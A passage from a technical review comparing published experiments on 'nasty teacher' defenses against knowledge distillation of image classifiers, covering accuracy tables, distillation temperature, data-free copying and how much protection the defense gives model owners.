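| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNetC-32 | 3.35 | – | – | 3.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 1.72 | 1.02 | – | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 | 6.68 | – | 7.76 | 7.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 65.67 | 62.11 | 65.75 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 2.63 | 2.55 | – | 3.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | 8.01 | – | 8.63 | 4.96 |
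| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 65.76 | 61.52 | 65.87 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 5.50 | 5.27 | – | 4.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 3.09 | 3.90 | – | 1.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 | 32.58 | – | 36.52 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 49.90 | 52.20 | 54.84 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 14.00 | 9.47 | – | – |
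| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | 13.90 | – | 36.03 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 50.31 | – | 54.79 | – |

(On CIFAR-10, Yilmaz and Keles print differences beside their accuracies that mostly compare a student of the nasty teacher with a student of the normal one. The losses here use their accuracies and baselines instead.)

Every group found a loss for every pair, and the groups agree fairly well on the size of the losses on the two CIFAR datasets. Their CIFAR-10 losses differ by at most 0.7 points. Kundu and colleagues averaged two runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviations for their ResNet students range from 0.04 to 0.85 points, so variation between runs could explain disagreements of about a point. Their MobileNetV2 students varied more on CIFAR-100, by up to 1.57 points, but the final accuracies of 7.13% and 7.72% are too low for this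 variation to explain. On Tiny-ImageNet, their MobileNetV2 student reached 4.81% accuracy.

Kundu and colleagues also trained a nasty ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a teacher that Ma and colleagues did not try there. A ResNet-18 student distilled from it lost 0.77 points and a ResNet-50 student lost 0.69, the smallest losses against a baseline that any of the four groups found. A MobileNetV2 student lost 1.36 points, whereas Jandial and colleagues' MobileNetV2 lost 58 points on the same dataset at a higher distillation temperature.

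Results disagree most on Tiny-ImageNet. ShuffleNetV2 lost 13.90 points when distilled from the nasty ResNet-50 in the 2021 paper and 36.03 in Jandial and colleagues' repetition, although both used the same ω and τ_A. Jandial and colleagues found almost the same loss with a ResNet-18 teacher, which gave no sign that the stronger teacher does less harm. The 2021 reversal on this dataset may therefore be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

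Baselines also vary more on Tiny-ImageNet than on the other datasets. Trained on labels alone, ResNet-18 reached 58.73% in Ma and colleagues' experiments and 63.07% in Kundu and colleagues', while ShuffleNetV2 reached 55.74% and 60.30%. Gaps of more than four points suggest that the groups trained the models or prepared the images differently, and either difference could also change the harm. Kundu and colleagues also used half of Ma and colleagues' value of ω on this dataset, which may explain why their ResNet-18 student lost 9.47 points instead of 14.00.

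Yilmaz and Keles's results complicate the case that the 2021 paper misprinted ω for CIFAR-10. They state a weight of 0.004, as Ma and colleagues do, while the other two groups used 0.04. But the losses Yilmaz and Keles report are close to everyone else's. Either a tenfold change in the weight matters surprisingly little, or they copied the number from the paper and ran the released code with whatever weight it contains.

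The loss compared with a normal teacher looks larger in the repeated experiments than it did in 2021. Ma and colleagues wrote that normal teachers raise students' accuracy by at most about 4 points, but in Kundu and colleagues' experiments they raised MobileNetV2's by 5.88 and 6.04 points on CIFAR-100 and by 7.98 on Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, a nasty ResNet-18 left MobileNetV2 52.20 points below its baseline, and therefore 60.18 points below its result with a normal teacher.

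### Students that are not harmed

Ma and colleagues conclude that "no student network can benefit" from a nasty teacher. This holds for all 30 of their combinations of student, teacher and dataset in the tables above. They did not test the plain CNN on CIFAR-100, but Jandial and colleagues did.

| Nasty or normal teacher | CNN baseline | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Change from baseline | Loss against normal teacher |
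|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.38 | 62.35 | 58.62 | +0.24 | 3.73 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.38 | 61.84 | 58.93 | +0.55 | 2.91 |

The CNN ends slightly above its baseline with both nasty teachers. Jandial and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, and two random seeds can easily differ by this much, so the result is weak evidence that a student can benefit and better evidence that it can avoid harm. The CNN still missed nearly all of the three to four points it would have gained from a normal teacher.

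Low capacity can't be the whole reason, since the same CNN lost 4.04 points on CIFAR-10 in the same paper. Temperature may also be part of it. Both runs used a distillation temperature of 4, but the CIFAR-100 teachers had trained at 20, which would make their false peaks smaller for this student.

Ye and colleagues tested the nasty teacher as a comparison for their own defense and found almost no harm in six more cases. Some of their networks were VGGs, an older design that stacks convolutional layers without shortcuts. They distilled at temperature 4, put 0.9 of the weight on imitation, and averaged three runs. Instead of the plain baseline, they compared each student with the same network trained with label smoothing, after trying 13 smoothing strengths.

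| Dataset | Nasty teacher | Student | Label smoothing | After nasty teacher | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | VGG-11 | 71.94 | 71.40 ± 0.34 | −0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65 | 72.44 ± 0.43 | −0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 | 71.94 | 72.01 ± 0.25 | +0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 78.76 | 78.41 ± 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 63.56 | 63.27 ± 0.14 | −0.29 |
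| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61 | 59.57 ± 0.22 | −1.04 |

The fourth row covers a pair that three other groups also tested, finding losses of 4.41, 5.27 and 5.50 points. In this row, the ResNet-18 student falls 0.35 points short of label smoothing but is more accurate than its nasty teacher, which reaches 77.31%. The student also scores 2.36 points above the 76.05% that Ye and colleagues list in an appendix for a ResNet-18 trained on labels alone, which makes it a far clearer counterexample to the 2021 claim than the plain CNN.

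The 2.36 figure may be too generous. Label smoothing would have to add 2.71 points to a ResNet-18 to explain the gap between 76.05% and 78.76%, but it added only 0.64 to their ResNet-50, so the two ResNet-18 figures may come from training runs that are not comparable. Even so, a small gain or loss is far from the five points that the other groups found.

The gap probably comes partly from the lower distillation temperature and partly from a milder nasty teacher. Ye and colleagues tried three weights on the divergence term and kept the largest that lowered the teacher's accuracy by less than half a point. On Tiny-ImageNet this was 0.001, a tenth of the 2021 value, and their printed loss has no τ_A² factor to amplify it. Their nasty ResNet-50 lost only 0.08 points of accuracy there, while the 2021 one lost 1.95. Distilling from the teachers that Ma and colleagues released, at both temperatures,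 would show how much each difference matters.

### Untested settings

None of these five papers distils from a nasty teacher trained on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images. Ye and colleagues run ImageNet experiments without the nasty teacher. Their closest result is for the Stingy Teacher, which gives sparse outputs. With a ResNet-34 teacher and a distillation temperature of 1, a ResNet-18 student reached 70.74%, against 70.89% with label smoothing, and MobileNetV2 reached 71.03%, against 70.93%. The Stingy Teacher had almost no effect in this setting, although it lowered student accuracy by more than 20 points on CIFAR-100 in Yilmaz and Keles's tests. The temperature may explain this difference as much as the dataset does.

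The nasty teacher experiments in these papers use images no larger than 64 pixels on a side, and the only task is assigning each image a single label. All the teachers and students are convolutional networks, and the largest teachers are ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-29. None are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The results can't safely be extended to larger images, transformers or other tasks, because the trends with teacher size and number of classes already change direction between CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

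## Effect of temperature, loss weight and available data

Most of the accuracies so far come from students that train on all of the teacher's original images with their labels and give imitation 0.9 of the loss weight. These students usually distil at the temperature used to train the nasty teacher. The owner can't enforce these conditions, because the copier chooses the distillation temperature τ_s and the loss weight α, and may have all, some or none of the images.

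### Distillation temperature

Ma and colleagues distilled students from a normal and a nasty ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at temperatures from 1 to 20. The nasty teacher lowered the students' accuracy at every temperature and generally did more harm at higher ones. A higher temperature raises the false peaks in the teacher's output relative to the right class. Ma and colleagues instead attribute the greater harm to noisier outputs, but softening adds no noise.

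The harm persisted at temperature 1, where the false peaks are small, and the cat photograph suggests a reason. The student's loss there amounts to a cross-entropy with a target that weights the teacher's probabilities by 0.9 and the label by 0.1. With the nasty teacher, this target gives cat 0.957 and truck 0.043, so a student that fits it perfectly has a cat logit about 3.1 above its truck logit. With the normal teacher, the closest wrong class is dog, with a logit about 4.1 below cat's. Training on labels alone would keep widening the gap. A small false peak can therefore still leave the student with a smaller margin for error.

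Low temperatures also reduce what the copier gains from a normal teacher. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained five students on CIFAR-100 with a normal teacher and no labels in the loss. At temperature 20, all five beat their baselines, by 0.71 to 2.47 points. At temperature 1, three of the five ended below their baselines, and the best gained only 0.58. So a copier who uses temperature 1 to limit the damage from a nasty teacher would also lose most of the benefit of a normal one.

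Kundu and colleagues varied the temperature from 2 to 20 while distilling a ResNet-50 teacher into a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100. With a normal teacher, the student stayed above its baseline even at the low end of this range. With a nasty teacher, a student they had redesigned to resist it outperformed the ordinary student at every temperature.

### Temperatures above 20

Neither sweep goes above a temperature of 20, so they don't show whether the harm keeps growing. Ye and colleagues write that distillation turns into label smoothing as the temperature approaches infinity. If that were true of the loss in these experiments, the harm would eventually have to shrink, because label smoothing treats all wrong classes alike and so has no false peaks. The claim seems plausible, since a very high temperature makes the teacher's probabilities almost equal, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation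 via Label Smoothing Regularization* reports that they come to resemble label smoothing's uniform distribution.

But the standard loss softens the student's probabilities too. Ye and colleagues cite Zheng and Yang (2024), who say in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* that this is why the comparison with label smoothing holds at temperature 1 but fails above it. They also measured the entropy of students' ordinary, temperature-1 outputs. Compared with training on labels, distillation at temperature 1 made these outputs more evenly spread, as label smoothing would, while distillation at temperature 4 made them less evenly spread.

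Hinton and colleagues showed that with the τ² factor, the standard loss instead approaches matching the teacher's logits as τ rises. Kim and colleagues add that the student's logits may all differ from the teacher's by the same constant. A nasty teacher's logits still contain the false peaks, so the harm should level off rather than disappear, like the push on the truck logit in the cat example.

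Softening only the teacher gives a different limit. With α = 0.9, the target for the cat photograph would approach 0.325 for cat and 0.225 for each other class as the temperature rises. This is strong label smoothing, and the truck peak disappears. Zheng and Yang recommend this variant for ordinary distillation because it improved their students, and one of Jandial and colleagues' attacks on nasty teachers uses it. So raising the temperature helps the copier only if the student's own temperature stays at 1.

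### A disagreement about MobileNetV2

On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2's accuracy collapsed when Jandial and colleagues distilled it from a nasty ResNet-18, but fell by only two points when Kundu and colleagues did. The table compares their full settings and results.

| | Jandial and colleagues | Kundu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ω and τ_A of the nasty teacher | 0.04 and 4 | 0.04 and 4 |
| Accuracy of the nasty teacher | 94.28% | 94.67% |
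| Distillation temperature | 20 | 4 |
| α | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Epochs | 160 | 180 |
| Student baseline | 89.58% | 90.12% |
| Student of the normal teacher | 89.30% | 91.36% |
| Student of the nasty teacher | 31.73% | 88.13% |

The teachers' settings match and their accuracies are close, so the cause is probably the students' training. Temperature is the most obvious difference, and Kundu and colleagues' MobileNetV2 did collapse on CIFAR-100, where they distilled at temperature 20 with the same low learning rate.

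That run was on a harder dataset, though, and its teacher was trained at temperature 20. Neither paper varies the temperature or the learning rate alone for this pair of networks. The longer schedule may also matter, since Kundu and colleagues keep the initial learning rate for 120 epochs and Jandial and colleagues for 80. Four runs on CIFAR-10, with both temperatures at both learning rates, would show which setting causes the collapse, or whether it takes both. These runs would need little compute because CIFAR-10 is small.

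The collapse at temperature 20 is less useful to a model's owner than it looks. With a normal teacher, Jandial and colleagues' MobileNetV2 ended 0.28 points below its baseline at temperature 20, while Kundu and colleagues' student gained 1.24 points at temperature 4. If this pattern is general, a copier who tried a few temperatures on CIFAR-10 would have no reason to pick 20, whether or not the teacher was nasty. A copier who tested the student on some held-out labelled images would also notice an accuracy of 32% at once. A careful copier would probably lose closer to the two points seen at temperature 4.

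### Loss weight

Lowering α makes the student rely more on the labels. Ma and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 1.0, using a normal and a nasty ResNet-18 as teachers. The nasty teacher lowered accuracy at every value, but a small α helped its students. Kundu and colleagues also found that lowering α from 0.9 to 0.2 helped a ResNet-18 taught by a nasty ResNet-50.

The nasty teacher still does harm at α = 0.1, even though the labels have nine times the weight of imitation and a stronger effect at the start of training. In the cat example at temperature 4, the labels push an untrained student's truck logit down harder than imitation pushes it up if α is below about 0.5. At temperature 20, this holds only if α is below about 0.17.

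The labels have less effect later in training. Their gradient on the truck logit is proportional to the student's own truck probability at temperature 1, which soon becomes tiny. The gradient from imitation doesn't shrink in this way, because the imitation loss compares softened probabilities. At temperature 4 and α = 0.1, if the student settles where the two gradients balance, its cat logit ends about 3.9 above its truck logit, compared with a gap of 3 in the teacher. With α = 0.9, the student's gap would be 3.02. So a small α widens the gap by less than one, and the false peak remains.

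Ma and colleagues argue that a copier can't escape the harm by lowering α, because the student then learns less from the teacher. At α = 0, the student is the baseline. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with normal teachers, students became more accurate as α increased, which supports this argument.

But students still gain from a normal teacher when α is small. Kim and colleagues list three students of a normal teacher, trained with α = 0.1 and a temperature of 5, that beat their baselines by 0.85, 1.03 and 1.45 points. With α = 1 and a temperature of 20, the same architectures gained 2.47, 1.56 and 2.16 points. The comparison is rough because some of the α = 0.1 figures may come from another group's training runs. A copier who suspects that a teacher is nasty could therefore use a small α and still get between a third and two thirds of the possible gain if the teacher turns out to be normal.

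### Fewer images

Someone copying a model may have only some of its training images. Ma and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 90% and kept the other settings the same. Students of the nasty ResNet-18 did worse than students of the normal one at every share they tested. On CIFAR-10, 10% of the training set is 5,000 images, or 500 per class.

The comparison with a normal teacher measures how much the defense takes away from the copier, but not whether a copier with few images should use the nasty teacher at all. Answering that would require comparing the student with a network trained on the same few labelled images without a teacher. That network's accuracy drops quickly as images become scarce, so a teacher helps more, and even a misleading one might be better than none.

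Jandial and colleagues distilled students from a nasty teacher using between 10% and 90% of the images, with both ordinary distillation and the attack that softens only the teacher's outputs. The attack's advantage was especially clear at 10% of the images, at about 15 points. Ordinary distillation therefore leaves unused much of the information in the nasty outputs that could help a student with little data. A student trained on few images has probably also been trained on fewer unusual cats, and would be more likely to mistake one for a truck.

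### Images without labels

At α = 1, the student uses no labels, so the top of the range Ma and colleagues tested also covers someone who copies the model using images without labels. The table compares Jandial and colleagues' two label-free students with the other results for the same networks.

| Student of a nasty ResNet-18 | Dataset | Without labels | With labels | Normal teacher, with labels | Baseline |
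|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | CIFAR-10 | 82.64 | 82.27 | 87.83 | 86.31 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | 64.41 | 63.67 | 74.43 | 71.43 |

A copier without labels can't train the baseline in the last column, which requires them. The alternative might be to pay people to label 50,000 images. Learning from the nasty teacher instead of a normal one lowers this copier's accuracy by about 5 or 10 points, but the resulting network is still right on 83% or 64% of the test images.

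The teacher also trained on these images, so its top answer is probably right for nearly all of them. A copier would more likely use other images. *SLaM* (2023), a paper on distilling with unlabelled examples, reports that teachers often misclassify such examples and that the errors make the student worse. It also reports that the true label is still likely to be among the teacher's top five or ten classes. A nasty teacher might make this less likely, because its false peaks take up some of those places.

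### No images at all

In data-free distillation, the copier first has to create images that suit the teacher. Ma and colleagues tested two methods. DAFL, short for Data-Free Learning, trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, against the teacher:

1. The generator produces a batch of images.
2. The frozen teacher classifies them.
3. A loss rewards the generator for images to which the teacher responds strongly.
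4. The gradient of this loss runs backwards through the teacher to the pixels, and from there into the generator, whose weights then change.
5. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on the generated images.

DeepInversion creates images without a generator. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the probability that the frozen teacher assigns to a chosen class. It also pushes the averages and variances of the image's features towards those stored in the teacher's normalisation layers during training, which makes the result look more like a training image.

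Ma and colleagues used DAFL, a data-free distillation method, to train ResNet-18 students separately from a normal and a nasty ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 92.49% accuracy with the normal teacher and 86.15% with the nasty one. On CIFAR-100, it reached 71.06% and 65.67%. These drops of 6.34 and 5.39 points are measured against the normal teacher's student, because someone copying a model without data has no baseline to compare with.

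In data-free copying, a nasty teacher can harm the student through both the training images and the targets, because it shapes both. Ma and colleagues show CIFAR-10 images that DeepInversion generated from a normal and a nasty ResNet-34 teacher. The normal teacher's images look realistic, while the nasty teacher's contain distorted noise and features of the wrong classes. These images suggest that a student of the nasty teacher learns from worse data, but the accuracies come from a different method, DAFL. Generating images with the normal teacher and taking the target probabilities from the nasty one could separate the two effects.

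Smaller students do worse in data-free distillation from a nasty teacher. When Jandial and colleagues combined DAFL with one on CIFAR-10, ShuffleNetV2 reached 70.04% accuracy, MobileNetV2 41.79% and the plain CNN 16.38%. They give no results for a normal teacher, so part of the damage may come from the difficulty of data-free distillation itself. MobileNetV2 did ten points better on synthetic images than on real ones, where it reached 31.73%. Better images can't explain this, but the data-free method may use gentler training settings. That would fit the idea that the collapse on real images comes from the temperature or the learning rate.

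### Does an API give enough access?

Ma and colleagues write that their data-free students see only the teacher's probabilities. This may be true of the student's own loss, but both methods generate the images using the gradient of the teacher's output with respect to the pixels, and computing it exactly takes the teacher's weights. DeepInversion also needs the statistics from the normalisation layers. An API returns neither the gradient nor these statistics. Ma and colleagues say in their introduction that data-free distillation is possible because the weights implicitly encode the training data, which is a reason to expect that someone copying the teacher without access to them would have trouble.

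Someone copying the model could estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so changing them one at a time would take 3,072 extra queries per image for every update. Cruder estimates need fewer queries, but the model's owner might still notice them or charge for them. A model released as a program is more exposed, because a determined user may be able to extract the weights from the file.

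Kundu and colleagues tested how much access to the teacher's internals matters, using a different data-free method called zero-shot knowledge transfer. It trains a generator to find images on which student and teacher disagree. In what they call the grey-box version, the loss also compares the two networks' intermediate feature maps. The black-box version drops this comparison. They used a ResNet-18 student and the CIFAR-10 dataset.

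| Teacher | Comparison of feature maps | Student of the normal teacher | Student of the nasty teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Yes | 93.41 | 87.70 | 5.71 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 90.54 | 80.34 | 10.20 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 22.08 | 20.95 | 1.13 |

With the feature maps, the nasty teacher lowers the student's accuracy by 6 to 10 points, about as much as in the 2021 DAFL experiments or somewhat more. Without them, the attack fails with either teacher, and the student is only about twice as accurate as random guessing. The nasty teacher adds little protection here, since the two results differ by only 1.13 points, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.91.

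Even the black-box version may assume more access than an API gives. The only change Kundu and colleagues describe is removing the feature-map term, so their generator may still learn from gradients through the teacher. However, the failure comes from the ordinary student rather than the outputs themselves, since their redesigned student reached about 80% from both teachers in the same black-box setting.

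These experiments are therefore weak evidence about an API user with no data, the case that motivated them. Where data-free distillation worked, the copier had access that an API wouldn't give. A user limited to an API would more realistically collect ordinary photographs from elsewhere and query the teacher with them, but none of these data-free experiments tested this.

### Using only the top label

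The simplest way around the false peaks is hard-label distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's predicted class and ignores the probabilities. Ma and colleagues mention that earlier defenses targeted attacks of this kind, in which someone labels their own images by querying a model. None of the work on nasty teachers described here tests a student trained this way, so what follows is inference.

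The 2021 nasty ResNet-18 is almost as accurate as the normal one on the CIFAR test images. Neither network trained on these images, so they fairly represent new photographs of the same kind. A copier who labelled such photographs with the nasty teacher would get almost the same labels as with the normal one, and so would presumably train almost the same student.

*Distilling Double Descent* (2021) argues that a teacher that returns only hard labels can be as effective as one that returns probabilities when it labels a large pool of unlabelled images. The argument assumes that the teacher's predictions roughly preserve the margin between the most likely class and the others. Hard labels do this if the teacher's top class is usually correct. A nasty teacher's false peaks on other classes then make no difference, because hard labels discard them.

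How much a copier gains from training on the nasty teacher's top labels depends on the data they already have. Someone with the original images and labels would gain almost nothing, since the teacher's top labels would mostly repeat the dataset's. The student would end near its baseline, which for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 means about 69% accuracy instead of 3%, but without the four points that a normal teacher would have added. Someone with unlabelled images would gain much more, because they could get labels by querying the nasty teacher.

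A copier who uses only the nasty teacher's top predictions loses the similarities between classes, which are the reason for distilling from probabilities. The student's confidence may also be less reliable. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies language models, a student trained only on its teacher's top prediction was poorly calibrated against the true data, while a student trained on the full probabilities was well calibrated. Training on the full probabilities isn't really an option for someone copying a nasty teacher, because those probabilities are distorted.

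## How much protection the harm gives the owner

A nasty teacher can leave a MobileNetV2 student at 3% accuracy, but the copier doesn't have to use that student. How much the defense protects the owner depends on what the copier could have had instead. Researchers have used three tests of whether the defense works, and the same results can meet one test and fail another.

### Three tests of success

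Ma and colleagues count a nasty teacher as successful if it is nearly as accurate as a normal one and ordinary distillation leaves its students clearly below their baselines. The second condition, the harm test, held for every student in their own results, but later groups found a few exceptions, such as the plain CNN on CIFAR-100. The test assumes that the copier uses the standard loss and accepts the resulting student.

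Jandial and colleagues drop this assumption. In their definition, copying succeeds if

accuracy with the teacher > accuracy without the teacher

where both are the best the student can reach. This is the baseline test. They also set a weaker condition for calling something a defense, which is that the student must do worse than it would with an undefended teacher. One teacher can meet this condition and still fail the baseline test, as the nasty ResNet-18 did with their plain CNN on CIFAR-100. That student ended slightly above its baseline but well short of what a normal teacher gave it.

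Yang and Ye (2024), in *Markov Knowledge Distillation*, call a model distillable if some distillation method, using only the model's inputs and outputs, produces a student more accurate than the same network trained alone with label smoothing. A model that withstands one method is "KD-resistant" to that method, but it is undistillable only if it withstands all of them.

Ye and colleagues adopted this label-smoothing test in 2025 for two reasons. They claim that distillation turns into label smoothing at very high temperatures, though this does not hold for the standard loss. They also argue that a copier who can do as well by smoothing the labels has no reason to use the teacher. The benchmark is usually only slightly harder to beat than the plain baseline. For the four teacher networks that Ye and colleagues trained with and without label smoothing, smoothing changed accuracy by between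 −0.05 and +0.64 points.

Experiments can show that a model is distillable, but they can't show that it is undistillable, because nobody can try every method. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this about their own defense, for which they have no formal proof.

### What a copier with labelled data loses

Ma and colleagues argue correctly that a company with the same training data still can't clone a nasty model by distillation, because its student would be much worse instead of better, but the company can also train on the labels and ignore the teacher. MobileNetV2 scored only 3.45% on CIFAR-100 with the nasty ResNet-18 as its teacher, but a copier who also trains it on labels alone and keeps the better student gets the baseline accuracy of 69.12%. The defense therefore deprives this copier of the 3.99 points that a normal teacher would have added, rather than the full 69.66-point gap between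 the students of the normal and nasty teachers.

More generally, the copier loses

accuracy with the normal teacher − the higher of (baseline, accuracy with the nasty teacher)

When the nasty teacher's student scores below its baseline, the copier can use the baseline student instead, so the owner's protection is only the gain that normal distillation would have given. In the main 2021 experiments, that gain was between 0.21 and 4.27 points. Harm below the baseline adds no protection against this copier, so a nasty teacher that destroys a student protects no better than one that lowers it two points below the baseline. To use this fallback, the copier needs one extra training run and some labelled images held back for the comparison.

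Withholding this gain lowers the teacher's own accuracy. The table compares the gain withheld with the accuracy lost for each nasty teacher, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Teacher | Owner's accuracy loss | Gain withheld from students |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.21 to 1.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.02 | 1.59 to 3.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 1.90 to 3.69 |
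| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 | 1.59 | 1.68 to 3.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 2.35 to 4.27 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 1.95 | 1.90 to 3.28 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNeXt-29 | 2.60 | 1.41 to 3.65 |

The copier gives up more accuracy than the owner in 20 of the 26 combinations of teacher and student behind this table. The owner gives up more in the other six, three on CIFAR-10, where a normal teacher barely helps any student, and three on Tiny-ImageNet. Comparing the owner's loss with the students' whole drop makes the defense look better, but that drop includes harm that a copier with labels can avoid.

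The owner's position looks even worse if a rival has the same data and uses the same network. Suppose both train a ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-100. If the owner releases the normal network, which has 81.85% accuracy, the rival can distil a copy that reaches 83.53%, 1.68 points ahead. If the owner releases the nasty network, at 80.26%, the rival can train on labels and reach about 81.85%, 1.59 points ahead. The defense therefore reduces the rival's lead by 0.09 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, it increases the lead from 1.41 points to 2.60. The method does much better for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where the lead falls from 1.59 points to 0.02.

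### Copiers who don't notice, or have no labels

The fallback argument assumes that the copier trains a baseline on labels alone, but a copier who trusts the teacher may not. An accuracy of 3% would reveal the problem, but many of the losses are less obvious. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 student of the nasty ResNet-18 reached 74.81%, which looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that labels alone give 77.44%. A copier who keeps this student loses 4.22 points compared with using a normal teacher, while one who trains the baseline and uses it instead loses 1.59. If half of all copiers checked, the average loss would be about 2.9 points.

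The harm has some value to the owner, and the most when the student's loss of accuracy is too small to arouse suspicion. But this value depends on copiers using the standard training method. Kundu and colleagues also tested their redesigned student on normal teachers, and in 11 of 12 combinations the better of its two outputs was more accurate than an ordinary student. A copier could therefore use this design every time without finding out whether a teacher is nasty.

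A copier with no labelled data, like the API user who motivated the defense, must choose between a damaged copy and no copy at all. By the baseline test, even the weakened students in Ma and colleagues' data-free experiments are successful copies, since the same network without a teacher could only guess.

Ma and colleagues answer that a drop of more than 5 points is unacceptable in security-demanding applications such as autonomous driving. That is fair for those applications, but the drop would matter less to someone who wants a cheap substitute for a photo-tagging service. When the copier has no data, the defense makes the copy worse but not useless.

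Some copiers who start without the data could also get it. Jandial and colleagues list several ways:

- a vendor who sold the owner the images may sell them to others
- the images may leak
- a large public dataset may be similar enough to stand in for them
- someone may reconstruct training images from the model itself, sometimes from its predicted labels alone

A copier who obtains the images with their labels can fall back on the baseline like anyone else.

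### What changed student training recovers

The fallback limits the owner's protection to the distillation gain. Three papers then tested whether a copier could get this gain back by training the student differently.

Kundu and colleagues (2021) mostly undid the harm but did not recover the usual gain from distillation. They distilled their redesigned student from nasty teachers in 12 combinations of teacher, student and dataset. In nine, the student finished above its baseline or within 0.3 points of it. In the other three, all with MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it finished 2.27 to 2.86 points below. Six of the 12 students beat their baselines, which would count as successful copying under the baseline test. But part of the redesigned student's training doesn't involve the teacher, and the baselines come from ordinary students, so some of the improvement may not come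 from the nasty teacher.

Jandial and colleagues (2022) got further with two methods, each of which beat the baseline in all 13 combinations they tried, though by as little as 0.1 points. In the best result for each combination, including runs that also used Kundu and colleagues' student, eight of the 13 students did better than an ordinary student of the normal teacher. The other five recovered between 74% and 87% of the normal gain.

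These comparisons favor the attacks somewhat. Jandial and colleagues chose the attack settings from a grid of well over a hundred combinations, but distilled from the normal teacher at one fixed setting for each type of student. Tuning distillation from the normal teacher as carefully would probably produce better students, so these figures may understate the protection that the nasty teacher still gives.

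The experiments without labels are harder to explain away, because the students beat baselines that were trained with labels. With one of the methods, a ShuffleNetV2 student trained only on the nasty teacher's outputs reached 74.17% on CIFAR-100, 2.74 points above its baseline. The plain CNN reached 87.48% on CIFAR-10, 1.17 points above its baseline.

Yang and Ye (2024) report that nasty teachers resisted the best earlier distillation methods, as measured by the label-smoothing test, but that their new method makes these teachers "fully distillable".

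### The 2025 results against label smoothing

Ye and colleagues then distilled nasty teachers with seven methods, including ordinary distillation, one of Jandial and colleagues' methods, and Yang and Ye's method. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over three runs, of the label-smoothing student, the student trained with Yang and Ye's method, and the best student from any of the seven methods.

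| Dataset | Nasty teacher | Student | Label smoothing | Yang and Ye's method | Best of seven | Best minus label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | VGG-11 | 71.94 | 73.44 | 73.44 | +1.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65 | 72.70 | 72.83 | +0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 | 71.94 | 72.03 | 72.03 | +0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 78.76 | 78.92 | 79.26 | +0.50 |
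| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 63.56 | 64.49 | 64.67 | +1.11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61 | 61.55 | 61.55 | +0.94 |

The nasty teacher was distillable in all six cases, as was every model protected by the other earlier defenses in the comparison. But it did not fail easily, since only 13 of the 42 students in these experiments beat label smoothing, and Jandial and colleagues' method produced such a student only once.

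Picking the best of seven results also favors lucky ones. The margins of 0.09 and 0.18 points are smaller than the variation between runs, since the standard deviations for ordinary students of these nasty teachers were between 0.14 and 0.43. Four of the margins are at least half a point, and Yang and Ye's method alone came out ahead in all six cases, which is harder to attribute to chance. Yang and Ye also wrote the 2025 paper with one other person, so these figures aren't an independent check on their method. The nasty teachers in this comparison were also milder than the 2021 ones, and a harsher one might have held out better but lost more accuracy.

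The label-smoothing test is pass/fail, so a very small difference can decide the result. With a ResNet-50 teacher and a VGG-11 student, the nasty teacher fails because its best student scores 0.09 points above label smoothing, while Ye and colleagues' own defense passes because its best student scores 0.08 points below. An owner would hardly notice a 0.17-point difference between two copies.

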